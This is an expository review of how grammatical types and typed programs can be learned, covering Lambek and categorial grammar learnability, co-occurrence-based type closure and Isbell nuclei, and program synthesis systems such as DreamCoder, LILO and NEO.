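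Each grammatical analysis in this system is a proof, and under the Curry–Howard correspondence it is also a program. The program for *Mary sleeps* applies the meaning of *sleeps* to the meaning of *Mary*. *Logical Computational Linguistics* (Morrill and Valentín, 2026) describes this match between syntax and meaning as perfect. It also explains that the calculus is decidable because every theorem has a proof that uses only parts of the formulas in the theorem itself, which leaves finitely many proofs to try. Every sentence therefore has finitely many readings.

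The calculus is still too weak for some human languages. Mati Pentus proved that it generates exactly the context-free languages (excluding the empty string), and Stuart Shieber had already shown that Swiss German is not context-free. Morrill and Valentín use a larger system, the displacement calculus, which handles such cases and is still decidable.

### The Buszkowski–Penn algorithm

Wojciech Buszkowski and Gerald Penn devised an algorithm that finds a rigid grammar, which is a basic categorial grammar that gives each word exactly one type. The algorithm takes sentences whose structure already marks, wherever two parts combine, which is the function and which is its argument. *Learning Rigid Lambek Grammars and Minimalist Grammars from Structured Sentences*, by Bonato and Retoré, describes the steps.

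The algorithm gives each whole sentence the type s and each argument a new variable. These determine the type of each function. In *Mary sleeps*, the function is *sleeps* and its argument is *Mary*, so *Mary* gets x₁ and *sleeps* gets x₁\s. In *the dog sleeps*, the argument of *sleeps* is the phrase *the dog*, which gets x₂, so *sleeps* gets x₂\s. Within *the dog*, *the* is the function and *dog* is its argument, so *dog* gets x₃ and *the* gets x₂/x₃.

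| Word | From "Mary sleeps" | From "the dog sleeps" | One type per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | x₁ | | x₁ |
| sleeps | x₁\s | x₂\s | x₁\s |
| the | | x₂/x₃ | x₁/x₃ |
| dog | | x₃ | x₃ |

*Sleeps* now has two types, but a rigid grammar allows each word only one. The algorithm unifies the two types by finding the most general substitution that makes them identical, which here is x₁ = x₂. *Mary* and *the dog* therefore share a type, although they have no word in common and the algorithm was not given the category of noun phrase. A linguist would call x₁ "noun phrase" and x₃ "noun".

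A third sentence, *the dog sees Mary*, shows how the grammar generalises. Here *sees* applies first to *Mary* and then to *the dog*, so unification gives it the type (x₁\s)/x₁. The grammar now also generates *Mary sees the dog*, *Mary sees Mary* and *the dog sees the dog*, none of which were in the data.

Requiring one type per word can also cause errors. Suppose the learner sees *the fish sleeps* and *they fish*. The first makes *fish* a noun, of type x₃, and the second gives it the type x₄\s, where x₄ is the type of *they*. Unification sets x₃ = x₄\s, which makes every noun a verb as well, so the grammar accepts *they dog* as a sentence. The algorithm fails on the grammatical sentence *fish fish*, because no finite type x equals x\s.

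### Learning from plain strings

Kanazawa proved in *Learnable Classes of Categorial Grammars* that the method has a guarantee in Gold's sense. For any *k* fixed in advance, basic categorial grammars with at most *k* types per word are identifiable in the limit from positive examples, whether these are structured examples or plain strings of words. The bound on types per word is essential, since without it the learner could account for each new sentence by giving its words new types that fit only that sentence.

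The proof relies on finite elasticity. A class of languages has this property if there is no infinite series of examples in which each new example rules out some language in the class that contained all the earlier ones. Kanazawa showed that the property carries over from structures to strings, because a string of words has only finitely many function–argument structures.

The number of possible structures is finite but can be very large. A ten-word sentence has 4,862 binary bracketings, and each of its nine combinations can have the function on the left or the right, giving about 2.5 million structures. Bonato and Retoré describe both extensions, to several types per word and to plain strings, as hardly tractable. The original algorithm is fast because it avoids both, and its typing and unification steps take linear time.

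Bonato and Retoré expected Kanazawa's methods to work for Lambek grammars too. Foret and Le Nir's *Rigid Lambek Grammars Are Not Learnable from Strings* (2002) proved that they do not work for plain strings, even with one type per word. Costa Florencio's *Rigid Grammars in the Associative-Commutative Lambek Calculus are not Learnable* summarises the argument. For each number *n*, some rigid Lambek grammar generates the strings that start with *c* and continue with *n* blocks, each a run of *b*'s followed by a run of *a*'s, where any run may be empty. Another rigid Lambek grammar generates *c* followed by *a*'s and *b*'s in any order. Any finite set of strings from this unrestricted language is also contained in one of the languages with limited blocks, so the unrestricted language has no tell-tale. The opponent can therefore use the same strategy as with *a*, *aa* and *aaa*, and no amount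 of computing power would help the learner.

Learning fails because Lambek's extra rules let two neighbouring expressions of type A/A combine into a single expression of type A/A, so one type can cover any number of repetitions. A limit of one type per word therefore restricts the class much less than it does for basic grammars. Kanazawa had suggested that numerical limits on a grammar might typically make a class learnable, and Costa Florencio cites these results as evidence against that. Learning from strings fails even if the grammar also strictly limits how deeply its functions can take other functions as arguments.

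### Where the structure would come from

Rigid Lambek grammars are learnable from structured examples. Bonato and Retoré proved this by extending the Buszkowski–Penn algorithm to proof trees with the types removed. These trees must show which part is the function, where each proof assumes a missing word, and where it removes that assumption. *Learning Lambek grammars from proof frames* (2013) concedes that identification in the limit requires too much structure in the examples.

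Even for basic grammars, the input already contains much of what the algorithm is meant to learn. Suppose someone marks *the dog* as the function in *the dog sleeps* and *sleeps* as its argument, but leaves *Mary sleeps* as before. The algorithm then gives *the dog* the type s/(x₁\s) and *Mary* the type x₁, so they no longer share a type, although the words and the bracketing are the same. Raw text does not mark functions and arguments, and according to Bonato and Retoré, even tagged corpora, which label each word, lack structures this rich. They point out that children get some structure from intonation and meaning. This is a reasonable argument for structured input in general, but children are unlikely to get anything as detailed as a proof tree.

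Plain strings do not solve this problem either, because a grammar can generate the right sentences with the wrong structure. Bonato and Retoré give the example of a grammar that treats *ate an* as a unit in *Adam ate an apple*. A linguist would reject this analysis, but comparing strings would not reveal the error.

Recent work studies how little extra information is enough for learning. In *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace*, Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) let the learner see the steps of a machine that accepts each string, which for an automaton means the sequence of states. This makes learning possible where Gold's theorem otherwise rules it out. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) use far less information. They attach one of a few colours to each initial segment of a string, and prove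 that *k* + 1 colours are enough for any countable collection of languages over an alphabet of *k* symbols. Two are enough if all the languages are regular and infinite.

These annotations are tiny compared with a proof tree, but raw text doesn't contain them either. The theorem establishes that suitable colours exist for each candidate language. Attaching them requires an annotator who knows which language is correct and a learner that knows how the same strings would be coloured for each candidate. Gastaldi and Pellissier propose generating types from counts of how words occur together in plain text, which would remove the need for an annotator.

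## Deriving types from co-occurrence statistics

The structuralist linguists, who followed Ferdinand de Saussure in the early twentieth century, used the term "paradigm" for the set of words that could fill a given position in a sentence. Gastaldi and Pellissier propose treating each paradigm as a type.

### Classes of interchangeable words

Paradigms let a learner produce combinations it has never seen. In an example from the linguist Louis Hjelmslev, the paradigms {p, m}, {e, a} and {t, n} combine in that order to give the eight English words *pet*, *pen*, *pat*, *pan*, *met*, *men*, *mat* and *man*. A learner that worked out the three paradigms from a few of these words could produce the rest. The same applies to sentences, with a paradigm of words at each position, and most of those combinations will never have occurred in the corpus.

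Paradigms also make word frequencies more informative. Per 100,000 words, Google Books contains about 10 occurrences of *boy*, 145 of *no*, 13 of *girl* and 63 of *man*. Comparing the frequencies of *boy* and *no* reveals little about the meaning of *boy*, because the two words are never alternatives for the same position. *Girl* and *man* can take the place of *boy*, so it is more informative that *boy* makes up about 12% of the occurrences of these three words. Gastaldi and Pellissier therefore separate the probability of a word in context into the probability of its class and the probability of the word within that class.

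Structuralists described the sounds and word forms of many languages with such classes, but struggled to find a general formal method for syntax.

### What makes the classes hard to find

A paradigm has to be exact, because one wrong member produces ungrammatical sentences. It also has to include words that fit a position but never appear there in the corpus. Gastaldi and Pellissier use the sentence *one girl has gone* to illustrate three obstacles to finding paradigms.

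They consider circularity the most important. *Had*, *is* or *was* could replace *has* in this sentence, but *have* and *were* could not. *Gone* restricts the position to auxiliary verbs, while *one* and *girl* restrict it to singular ones. But the text doesn't label *girl* as singular. The evidence that it is singular is that *boy* and *man* can replace it here while *boys* and *men* cannot, and this depends on the verb being *has* instead of *have*. A learner therefore needs the class of *girl* to find the class of *has*, and vice versa.

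Another obstacle is hierarchical composition, the way words form phrases that then act as units. In *one girl has gone*, *one* and *girl* form a phrase that requires a singular verb. In *one day the girl was gone*, *one* belongs with *day* and has no effect on the verb. Most distributional methods treat everything around the verb as a single unanalysed context, so they cannot tell these cases apart. In Noam Chomsky's still harder example, *the boy and the girl have*, the verb is plural although no word before it is, so the plural must come from the phrase as a whole.

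Classes can also mix parts of speech. *Courage* and *money* could replace *gone* in *one girl has gone*, so the class for that position contains both participles and nouns, and the sentence alone provides no way to separate them.

Gastaldi and Pellissier are encouraged by several studies that found syntactic structure in neural networks trained only on text. These findings are good evidence that text contains the necessary information, but much weaker evidence for any particular way of making it explicit.

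### Orthogonality and closure

Gastaldi and Pellissier's method comes from proof theory, especially Jean-Yves Girard's work on linear logic, in which types arise from the way programs interact. Two programs might count as interacting successfully if running them together terminates. They suggest that two linguistic expressions interact successfully if their co-occurrence in relevant contexts is statistically significant.

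The orthogonal of a set of expressions contains every expression that combines successfully with all members of the set. The orthogonal of the orthogonal is the set's closure, which contains the original set and possibly other expressions. A set that equals its closure is a type. Because word order matters, each set has a left orthogonal, containing the expressions that can come before every member, and a right orthogonal, containing those that can come after.

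This definition allows for the circularity between a class and its orthogonal. Any two sets that determine each other satisfy it, so the learner does not have to establish either one first.

For the sentence *she must know*, Gastaldi and Pellissier looked up the ten most frequent words at each position in Google Books from 1900 to 2019.

| First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|
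| he, I, one, she, they, we, you | could, did, may, might, must, should, would, 'd, will, 'll | also, be, do, get, go, have, know, make, not, take |

They then allowed every combination of the three classes, which turns 27 words into 700 strings. The right orthogonal of {may, might, must} is the whole third class, because every word in that class can follow all three. The words that can precede every word in the third class are the ten in the second position, so the closure of {may, might, must} is the whole class of auxiliaries.

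However, this result follows from the decision to count all 700 combinations as successful. Any non-empty part of the second class would have closed to the same ten words, even *did* alone. One of the 700 strings is *she did be*, which is not standard English. The example illustrates the definition well but does not test whether the method finds the right classes in a corpus.

Suppose we count only combinations that standard English allows, and consider just *know* and *be* in the third position. Both can follow *may*, *might* and *must*, but only *know* can follow *did*, so the closure of {may, might, must} now correctly excludes *did*. But if *might be* is missing from the corpus by chance, the right orthogonal shrinks to {know} and the closure includes *did* again, which merges the two classes.

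### Phrases and subclasses

To handle phrases, Gastaldi and Pellissier build larger types from smaller ones. For example, *must know* has the type Aux⊗Verb, an auxiliary followed by a verb. The phrase has its own orthogonal, so it need not behave like any word in it. *She* can have the type of expressions that form a sentence when an Aux⊗Verb follows, written s/(Aux⊗Verb) in the Lambek calculus. In *The Logic of Language* (2020), which gives an earlier version of the proposal, Gastaldi and Pellissier present this as a way to treat classification and dependency together, where other work tends to separate them.

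The types describe how a phrase behaves once someone has identified it. Finding the phrases is a separate problem, and the 2021 paper leaves the division of text into units for later work.

They suggest using additional contexts to divide mixed classes. The third class in the table contains eight verbs and the adverbs *also* and *not*. They looked up the ten most frequent words after *she must also* and after *she must not*. Seven of the eight verbs appear on at least one list and neither adverb does, so the lists nearly separate the verbs from the adverbs. The exception is *get*, which is on neither list. The second list also contains *only*, which a learner would misclassify if it treated every word on that list as a verb.

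Gastaldi and Pellissier call the value of their ideas primarily speculative and say that only empirical results can establish their validity. They also leave open how to decide which co-occurrences are statistically significant, a problem they describe as extremely challenging.

### From yes-or-no tests to weights

Later work replaces the yes-or-no test with a number. Gastaldi, Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *A Calculus of Types in Isbell Nuclei*, start with a set of expressions, a way of joining them, and a function p that gives each expression a real number. They define

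M(a, b) = p(ab) − p(a) − p(b)

where ab is a followed by b. If p is the logarithm of an expression's probability, M(a, b) is the pointwise mutual information of a and b as neighbours. The mathematics works for any p, so it does not depend on this interpretation.

Each expression now carries a weight. An expression a with weight α combines successfully with b at weight β if α + β ≤ M(a, b). A higher weight is therefore a stricter demand, since it requires partners with a stronger association. A type no longer simply includes or excludes an expression. It sets the largest weight, f(a), that each expression a may have, while g(b) is the largest weight for each expression b that follows. Two minimisations connect them:

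g(b) = the minimum over all a of M(a, b) − f(a)

f(a) = the minimum over all b of M(a, b) − g(b)

The first line takes the orthogonal of f, and the second takes the orthogonal of the result. If the second line returns the original f, then f is a fixed point. Gastaldi and colleagues prove that the types defined by weighted orthogonality are exactly these fixed points. Category theorists already knew the collection of such pairs (f, g) as the Isbell nucleus of M, so the result connects two separate areas of mathematics.

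Suppose there are two words and two following contexts, and let M have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). With natural logarithms, the entry 2 means that the first word occurs with the first context about 7.4 times as often as it would by chance, and an entry of 0 means that a word and context occur together exactly as often as they would by chance.

Let f = (2, 0). The first context gets the minimum of 2 − 2 and 0 − 0, which is 0. The second gets the minimum of 0 − 2 and 1 − 0, which is −2, so g = (0, −2). When we map g back to the words, the first word gets the minimum of 2 − 0 and 0 + 2, which is 2, and the second gets the minimum of 0 − 0 and 1 + 2, which is 0. The result is the original f, so f is a type.

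Starting from f = (3, 0), the first minimisation gives g = (−1, −3). In the second minimisation, the first word gets the minimum of 2 + 1 and 0 + 3, which is 3, and the second word gets the minimum of 0 + 1 and 1 + 3, which is 1. The closure is therefore (3, 1), and another round leaves it unchanged. Closure has raised the second word's weight from 0 to 1, because the contexts that accept the first word at weight 3 would also accept the second word at weight 1.

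Adding 1 to both weights in the type (2, 0) gives the type (3, 1). A companion paper, *Projective metric geometry of tropical nuclei* (Gastaldi, Jarvis and colleagues, 2026), treats two types that differ by a constant like this as the same point. Only the difference between the two weights then matters, and in this example every difference from −1 to 2 gives a type. Two words and two contexts thus produce a continuum of types, unlike a list of parts of speech.

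The companion paper recovers separate classes from this continuum. For each word and context, it computes the gap M(a, b) − f(a) − g(b), which is how far the pair is from the limit on its weights. It then treats the pairs whose gap is at or below some threshold as the successful combinations in a yes-or-no table. For f = (1, 0) in the example, g is (0, −1) and the gaps form the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2).

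| Threshold | Contexts kept for the first word | Contexts kept for the second word | Resulting classes of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | second | first | two separate classes |
| 1 | both | first | one class inside the other |
| 2 | both | both | a single class |

The classes therefore depend on the threshold and on the f we start from. Gastaldi and colleagues consider thresholding M directly unhelpful because they see no meaningful structure in the result. But their results are geometric, and someone who wanted word classes would still need a linguistic reason to choose a particular f and threshold.

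### How types combine

A grammar also needs rules for combining types. The obvious rule forms the product A·B by joining every expression in A to every expression in B and taking the closure of the result. Gastaldi and colleagues show that if the closure tests expressions on one side only, this product can fail to be associative, meaning that (A·B)·C and A·(B·C) can be different types.

In English, for example, the result can depend on which words of *an old house* we join first. The same words can follow *old house* and *new house*, so a test based only on what comes next puts both phrases in one type. If we join *old* and *house* first and take the closure, the result includes *new house*, and putting *an* in front then produces *an new house*. If we instead join *an* and *old* first, the closure may add *a new*, which leads to *a new house*, but it does not add *an new*, because no continuation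 of that string is grammatical.

Gastaldi and colleagues give a numerical example with four expressions, whose values of p are 0, −3, 1 and 4. Multiplying the same three types in the two possible ways gives maximum weights of (−8, −2, −2, −8) and (−5, −2, −2, −5).

Their solution is to test each expression with something on both sides. For an expression b with x before it and z after it, they define

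M₃(x, b, z) = p(xbz) − p(x) − p(b) − p(z)

and require the three weights to add up to no more than this value. They call the closed sets for this test middle types. *Old house* and *new house* now belong to different types, because only one of them fits between *an* and *was*.

The product of middle types is always associative. Testing ab between x and z is the same as testing a between x and bz, or b between xa and z. Any expression that closure adds to one factor has therefore already passed every test involving its new neighbours. In the English example, closure can no longer add *new house* to the type of *old house*, so *an new house* never arises.

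Middle types also have the two slashes of the Lambek calculus, A\C for what forms a C after any A and C/B for what forms a C before any B. Gastaldi and colleagues prove the law that relates them to the product:

A·B ⊆ C exactly when B ⊆ A\C, and exactly when A ⊆ C/B

Lambek stipulated the slashes as part of a logic of grammar. Here they follow from joining expressions and measuring the results. This is an advance on the 2021 proposal, which only sketched the connectives.

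The theorem holds for every function p, including one that assigns random numbers to strings, so the fact that middle types obey Lambek's laws is not evidence that they correspond to noun phrases or verbs. A usable Lambek grammar also needs a lexicon that gives each word a manageable number of types, and the theorem does not select one. The theorem does not contradict the proof that rigid Lambek grammars cannot be learned from strings, because it takes the values of p as given and does not involve a learner.

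### Concept lattices

Yes-or-no closure has a longer history outside linguistics. Lucquin, Pellissier and Seiller (2026), in *Linear Realisability and Implicative Algebras*, point out that types of this kind generalise formal concepts. Given a table of objects and their attributes, a formal concept pairs a set of objects with the set of all attributes they share, provided no other object has all of those attributes. These concepts, ordered by inclusion, form a concept lattice.

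Around 2010, the computational linguist Alexander Clark used concept lattices to learn grammars. Clark's objects are strings and the attributes are contexts, each with a left part and a right part. A string has a context if putting the string between the two parts gives a grammatical sentence. This is the yes-or-no counterpart of the test for middle types. Clark's lattice also has a product and two slashes.

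Clark went further toward a usable grammar. The lattice can be infinite, so Clark's algorithm selects a limited number of concepts and uses them as the categories of a context-free grammar. Clark proved that it identifies the correct grammar in the limit for a certain class of languages. But besides a corpus, the learner needs a way to check whether any string it constructs is grammatical. If *might be* is absent from the sample, the learner can check that string and avoid the mistake with *did*.

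A learner cannot get answers to such questions from a corpus. Clark's results show that closure can lead to a correct grammar, but only when reliable yes-or-no judgements are available. Gastaldi and Pellissier want to replace those judgements with statistics, which is harder. The theorems about the nucleus are weaker evidence for closure than Clark's results because they do not guarantee that a learner will reach a correct grammar.

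### A category of texts

Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An Enriched Category Theory of Language*, also start from probabilities but do not group words into classes. A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them. Here the objects are texts, and the arrow from x to y has a value, the probability π(y | x) that y extends x. In their example, the arrow from *red* to *red firetruck* has the value 0.02 and the arrow to *red idea* has 0.00001. The arrow to *blue sky* has 0, because that phrase does not contain *red*. The values multiply along a path, so π(z | y) · π(y | x) = π(z | x).

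One proposal defines the meaning of a text x as the function that assigns π(c | x) to every text c. These functions can be combined in ways that single texts cannot. At each text, the function for "red and blue" takes the smaller of the values for "red" and "blue", and the function for "red or blue" takes the larger. The functions also support a form of implication that depends on context. In the simplest version, without probabilities, *red* implies *blue* in the context *French flag* if every text that contains *French flag* and *red* also contains *blue*. *Red* does not imply *blue* in the context *ruby*, because some texts mention a red ruby and nothing blue.

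The version with probabilities takes a minimum over all texts, so the value is 0 if even one text with non-zero probability contains *French flag* and *red* but not *blue*. A language model gives almost any string some probability, so nearly every interesting implication would have the value 0 if computed exactly from a model.

The construction needs no grammar as input, whereas an earlier categorical approach to meaning required someone to choose one. Bradley and colleagues argue that language models continue texts grammatically without being given a grammar, which suggests that the probabilities already contain all the important grammatical information. They may well be right, but the information is as implicit in the probabilities as it is in the model. Each text is a separate object, and nothing in the category marks *the dog* and *Mary* as both being noun phrases. Closure is more useful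 for extraction because it at least gives candidate groups of expressions that belong together.

### Exact closure on real text

Of these works, only the 2021 paper by Gastaldi and Pellissier uses corpus data, and only for a toy example. The probabilities for *red firetruck* and *red idea* are illustrations, and the calculus of types has been worked out on small artificial systems. None of this tests whether closure recovers the grammar of a natural language.

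Sparse data would be a serious problem for such a test. To belong to a type, a word must combine successfully with every member of the orthogonal. If a word fits all 100 contexts in the orthogonal, and each combination has an independent 99% chance of appearing in the corpus, the word passes the test only about 37% of the time. With 1,000 contexts, it almost never passes.

Missing combinations can also multiply the number of types. If 20 words are all grammatical in the same 20 contexts, complete data puts them in a single class. But if the corpus lacks one context for each word, and a different one each time, every subset of the words is equal to its closure. This gives more than a million types, even though the corpus still contains 95% of the 400 combinations.

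If we relax the rule to admit a word that passes 95% of the tests, closing a set may remove some of its own members, and closing it a second time may change it again. A type would no longer reliably be a fixed point, and the theorems would not apply.

Using weights limits the effect of small errors in M. If every entry of M is accurate to within ε, every weight in the closure of a given f is accurate to within 2ε, since each of the two minimisations adds an error of at most ε. In the worked example, lowering the first entry of M from 2 to 1.9 makes the closure of (2, 0) equal to (2, 0.1), whereas a yes-or-no test might have merged two classes.

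But corpus estimates have much larger errors, and the largest are for rare combinations. If a phrase occurs once instead of twice, the logarithm of its estimated probability changes by 0.69. If it never occurs, the logarithm is minus infinity, which the definition of p does not allow. The nucleus can handle infinite entries, but then the *might be* problem returns, because a context drops out of the tests if any word with a finite weight never occurs in it.

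The usual remedy is smoothing, which gives unseen combinations a small positive probability. But the minimisations select the lowest values of M, which tend to belong to unseen combinations, so the resulting types might depend more on the smoothing rule than on the corpus. Random errors also bias the minimum downwards instead of averaging out. If 1,000 contexts should all give the same value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the minimum will typically be about 1.6 too low.

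Middle types make the shortage of data worse because they require estimates for an expression together with what comes before and after it, and longer strings are rarer. A trained language model could supply these estimates, since it assigns a probability to nearly any string, including ones that no corpus contains. The types would then describe the model's probabilities, which may differ most from the language's actual probabilities for strings that people rarely write.

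## Learning typed programs from examples

Deriving types from text is hard because the learner has to find both the types and the rules for combining them in the same noisy data. In program synthesis, a person supplies the types. The learner receives a small typed language and a few examples of inputs and outputs, then searches for a program that reproduces them. For example, a program that reverses a list and adds one to each number turns the input [7 2 3] into the output [4 3 8]. The program is already explicit, so the hard part is the search.

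### How types cut the search

An example language has four leaves: the numbers 0 and 1, the empty list *nil*, and the input list *xs*. It also has three functions. *Length* counts the items in a list, *cons* puts a number at the front of a list, and *plus* adds two numbers.

If we ignore types, any expression can fill any argument. Let N(d) be the number of expressions with functions nested at most d deep, so that N(0) = 4. An expression at the next depth is a leaf, *length* applied to one smaller expression, or *cons* or *plus* applied to two:

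N(d + 1) = 4 + N(d) + 2 · N(d)²

This gives N(1) = 4 + 4 + 32 = 40 and N(2) = 4 + 40 + 3,200 = 3,244. Most of these expressions are nonsense, such as *length 0*.

If we respect types, we have to count numbers and lists separately. A number is 0, 1, the length of a list, or the sum of two numbers. A list is *nil*, *xs*, or a number put at the front of a list. With n(d) numbers and l(d) lists, starting from two of each:

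n(d + 1) = 2 + l(d) + n(d)²

l(d + 1) = 2 + n(d) · l(d)

At depth one there are 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 numbers and 2 + 4 = 6 lists. At depth two there are 2 + 6 + 64 = 72 numbers and 2 + 48 = 50 lists, which makes 122 expressions.

| Maximum depth | Ignoring types | Numbers | Lists | Respecting types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 3,244 | 72 | 50 | 122 |
| 3 | 21,050,320 | 5,236 | 3,602 | 8,838 |

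Types shrink the search by a factor of about 27 at depth two and about 2,400 at depth three. If the examples show that the answer is a number, the learner can also skip programs that return lists, which leaves 72 candidates at depth two.

There are still about 46 million well-typed programs at depth four, and useful programs are often deeper. Many well-typed programs are also duplicates. For example, *Plus 1 0* is well typed but computes the same number as 1.

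### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) makes deep programs shallow by adding new functions to the language as it learns. It starts with a base language and a training set of typically 100 to 200 tasks, then repeats three phases.

In the first phase, "waking", DreamCoder tries to solve a random batch of the tasks. It enumerates well-typed programs, starting with the most probable, and runs each one on the examples. It scores a program ρ for a task x by the product

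P(x | ρ) · P(ρ | L)

where L is the current library of functions. For ordinary input–output tasks, the first factor is 1 if the program reproduces every example and 0 otherwise. The second factor favours short programs made of commonly used functions. DreamCoder keeps up to five of the best solutions to each task.

A neural network determines the order of the enumeration. It reads the examples once and produces a table of how likely each function is to appear as each argument of every other function. Looking up values in the table is fast, so the network does not slow the search down.

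The second phase compresses the solutions. Suppose six solutions contain the same ten-symbol fragment, for a total of 60 symbols. Defining the fragment once and calling it by name six times takes about 10 + 6 = 16, so the fragment is worth adding to the library. Defining a fragment that occurs only once would take 11 symbols instead of 10. Supporters of readable world-models rely on the same idea of description length, and here it has a working implementation.

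The shared fragment is often not visible in the solutions as first written. Ellis and colleagues give the example of two recursive programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from every number. The programs have few meaningful parts in common, but each can be rewritten using *map*, a standard functional programming procedure that applies a given function to every item in a list. The only difference is then whether that function doubles or subtracts one. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite these programs, and DreamCoder stores them in a graph with about a million nodes, which it computes in minutes.

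In the third phase, "dreaming", DreamCoder trains the network. A hundred or so tasks are too few for that, so DreamCoder generates half of the training data by assembling random programs from the library and running them to produce new tasks. It then trains the network to predict the most probable solution to each task, which may differ from the random program that generated it. This teaches the network to favor one version among the many equivalent programs that types allow. In a small test with addition, 2.5% of the programs sampled from the network added zero, compared with 31.9% when Ellis and colleagues trained it to predict the whole range of solutions instead.

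Sorting a list shows how the phases build on each other. DreamCoder first learned *filter*, which keeps the items that pass a test. It used *filter* to define the maximum of a list, used the maximum to define the *n*th largest number, and then sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program written in the starting language has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

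### How much the library helps

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains, including list processing, regular expressions and fitting curves to data. In those three, it did at least as well as the best alternative method.

| Domain | Result |
|---|---|
| Text editing, such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T." | 3.7% of 108 problems before learning, 79.6% after, with ten minutes per problem |
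| Drawing pictures with a simulated pen | Nearly 100%; at most 60% without the library or without the network |
| Planning how to build block towers | Nearly 100%; at most 60% without the library or without the network |
| Finding 60 physical laws and identities from numerical data | 93.3% in the best of five runs, 84.3% on average |
| Basic recursive programming | All 20 problems |

The text-editing figures come from an earlier version of *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which also compared the system with typed enumeration alone. The enumeration tried up to 400 million programs over 24 hours for each task. No alternative method solved more than 60% of the held-out drawing or tower tasks, so pruning by type alone was not enough.

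The improvement in text editing reflects both the library and the trained network. Freezing the library and running the same search with and without it measures the library's contribution. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) did this in *LILO* on harder versions of the domains, using a variant of DreamCoder that also learns from descriptions of the tasks.

| Library available to the search | String editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
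|---|---|---|---|
| Starting language only | 22.0% | 29.1% | 0.9% |
| DreamCoder's | 41.6% | 91.6% | 30.6% |
| Compressed from a language model's solutions, with search | 55.7% | 89.0% | 27.6% |
| LILO's | 64.3% | 92.6% | 41.1% |

The search here used no descriptions and the same settings throughout, so the differences come from the libraries. Learned functions make enumerative search much more effective.

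### Adding a language model

LILO keeps DreamCoder's loop but uses a language model, OpenAI's Codex, to propose programs. Codex writes them from an English description of the task, a list of the library's functions and some solved examples. Type inference and a test run filter out the bad ones. A slower enumerative search then looks for solutions the model missed.

Codex's main advantage over enumerative search is prior knowledge. Many string-editing tasks involve vowels, and an enumerative search would have to find the right five letters among 26⁵ (about 12 million) combinations. Codex learned during training which letters are vowels. Once several solutions contain the expression "a or e or i or o or u", a compression program called Stitch adds it to the library. Grand and colleagues estimate that one round of proposals from the language model costs as much as 48 processor-hours of DreamCoder's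 search.

LILO also adds a documentation step. Stitch gives its functions names such as *fn_42*, which made them hard for the language model to use. On string editing, Codex solved an average of 76.1% of the tasks with no library, but only 53.2% with a library of functions with such names. Grand and colleagues therefore had another language model write a name and a description for each function, so that *fn_42* became *vowel_regex*. This raised the rate to 62.9%, still lower than with no library.

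With the enumerative search switched back on, LILO reached 77.1%, while Codex with the same search and no library reached 76.6%. The two were also nearly equal on questions about scenes. On drawing, LILO averaged 49.0% and Codex with search averaged 37.8%, but LILO's three runs had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. So these experiments give little evidence that a library helps a language model solve tasks, although it clearly helps an enumerative search. Codex is much weaker than current models, which would probably need the library even less.

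The stronger reason to keep compressing is that people can read the result. But the generated documentation is not always reliable. For one polygon-drawing function, it described the side length as doubling when it is constant. The code is correct and a checker could still verify it, but someone who relied on the description would misunderstand it. Wentworth's objection about labels applies here too, because a second statistical learner writes the labels.

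Some of what a network can do may also be hard to obtain as a program. Researchers trained two sets of networks with the same architecture on the same synthetic problems. One set wrote a program that explained the examples, and the other predicted the answer directly. Each approach failed on most of the problems that the other solved. A learner that must answer with programs would therefore miss some problems that a direct predictor gets right.

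### Learning the primitives as well

DreamCoder and LILO both build on primitives that people chose. The Neural Theorizer (NEO) tries to learn the primitives too. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) train it on pairs of observations taken before and after a change. The data does not indicate which operations caused the change or which pairs share a cause.

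NEO has a fixed number of codes, each of which can come to represent an operation. An encoder turns the first observation x into a vector, which is the starting state. At each step, one network compares the current state with the target y and picks a code, and a second network computes the next state from the current state and the code. After several steps, the chosen codes form a program, such as "code 4, code 1, code 4", and a decoder turns the final state back into an observation.

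The training loss has three parts:

loss = reconstruction error + a · codebook loss + b · grounding loss

The reconstruction error compares the decoded result with y. The codebook loss keeps the operations discrete by tying the first network's output to one of the available codes. The grounding loss decodes every intermediate state into an observation, encodes it again and penalises any difference from the original state, so each intermediate state has to correspond to something that looks like a real observation. When Baek and colleagues removed this loss, every success rate fell to zero.

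NEO also has to decide how long each program should be. It picks the number of steps k that minimises

λᵏ · (reconstruction error after k steps)

With λ above 1, an extra step lowers the score only if it divides the error by more than λ. Suppose λ is 1.1 and the errors after one, two and three steps are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.095. The scores are 0.55, 0.121 and 0.126, so NEO stops after two steps.

Baek and colleagues present this as a preference for the shortest accurate explanation, which should lead to reusable primitives. Their ablation does not fit that rationale well. With 36 codes, the codes reproduced only 21% of the true single-step changes when λ was 1.2, but all of them when λ was 0.8, which rewards longer programs. When programs are too short, one code has to represent a whole sequence of moves. Breaking changes into small steps helped here, and a strong preference for brevity discourages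 that.

Baek and colleagues test whether a program captures the change itself by inferring it from one pair of observations and applying it to a new starting observation that underwent the same hidden change. In the simplest domain, an object moves up, down, left or right on a 10 × 10 grid. The hardest training set included "up" as a single move, but the other three moves occurred only within longer sequences.

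| Method | Combinations seen in training | New combinations | Longer programs (4–8 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discrete code per change | 98.3% | 0% | 0% |
| One continuous vector per change | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| NEO | 91.1% | 93.3% | 84.5% |
| NEO, choosing among 64 sampled programs | 97.0% | 97.6% | 90.7% |

The method with a continuous vector shows why the test needs a new starting observation. It reproduced 97.5% of the original pairs in the first column, but almost none of its explanations transferred, apparently because the vector stored information about the particular outcome.

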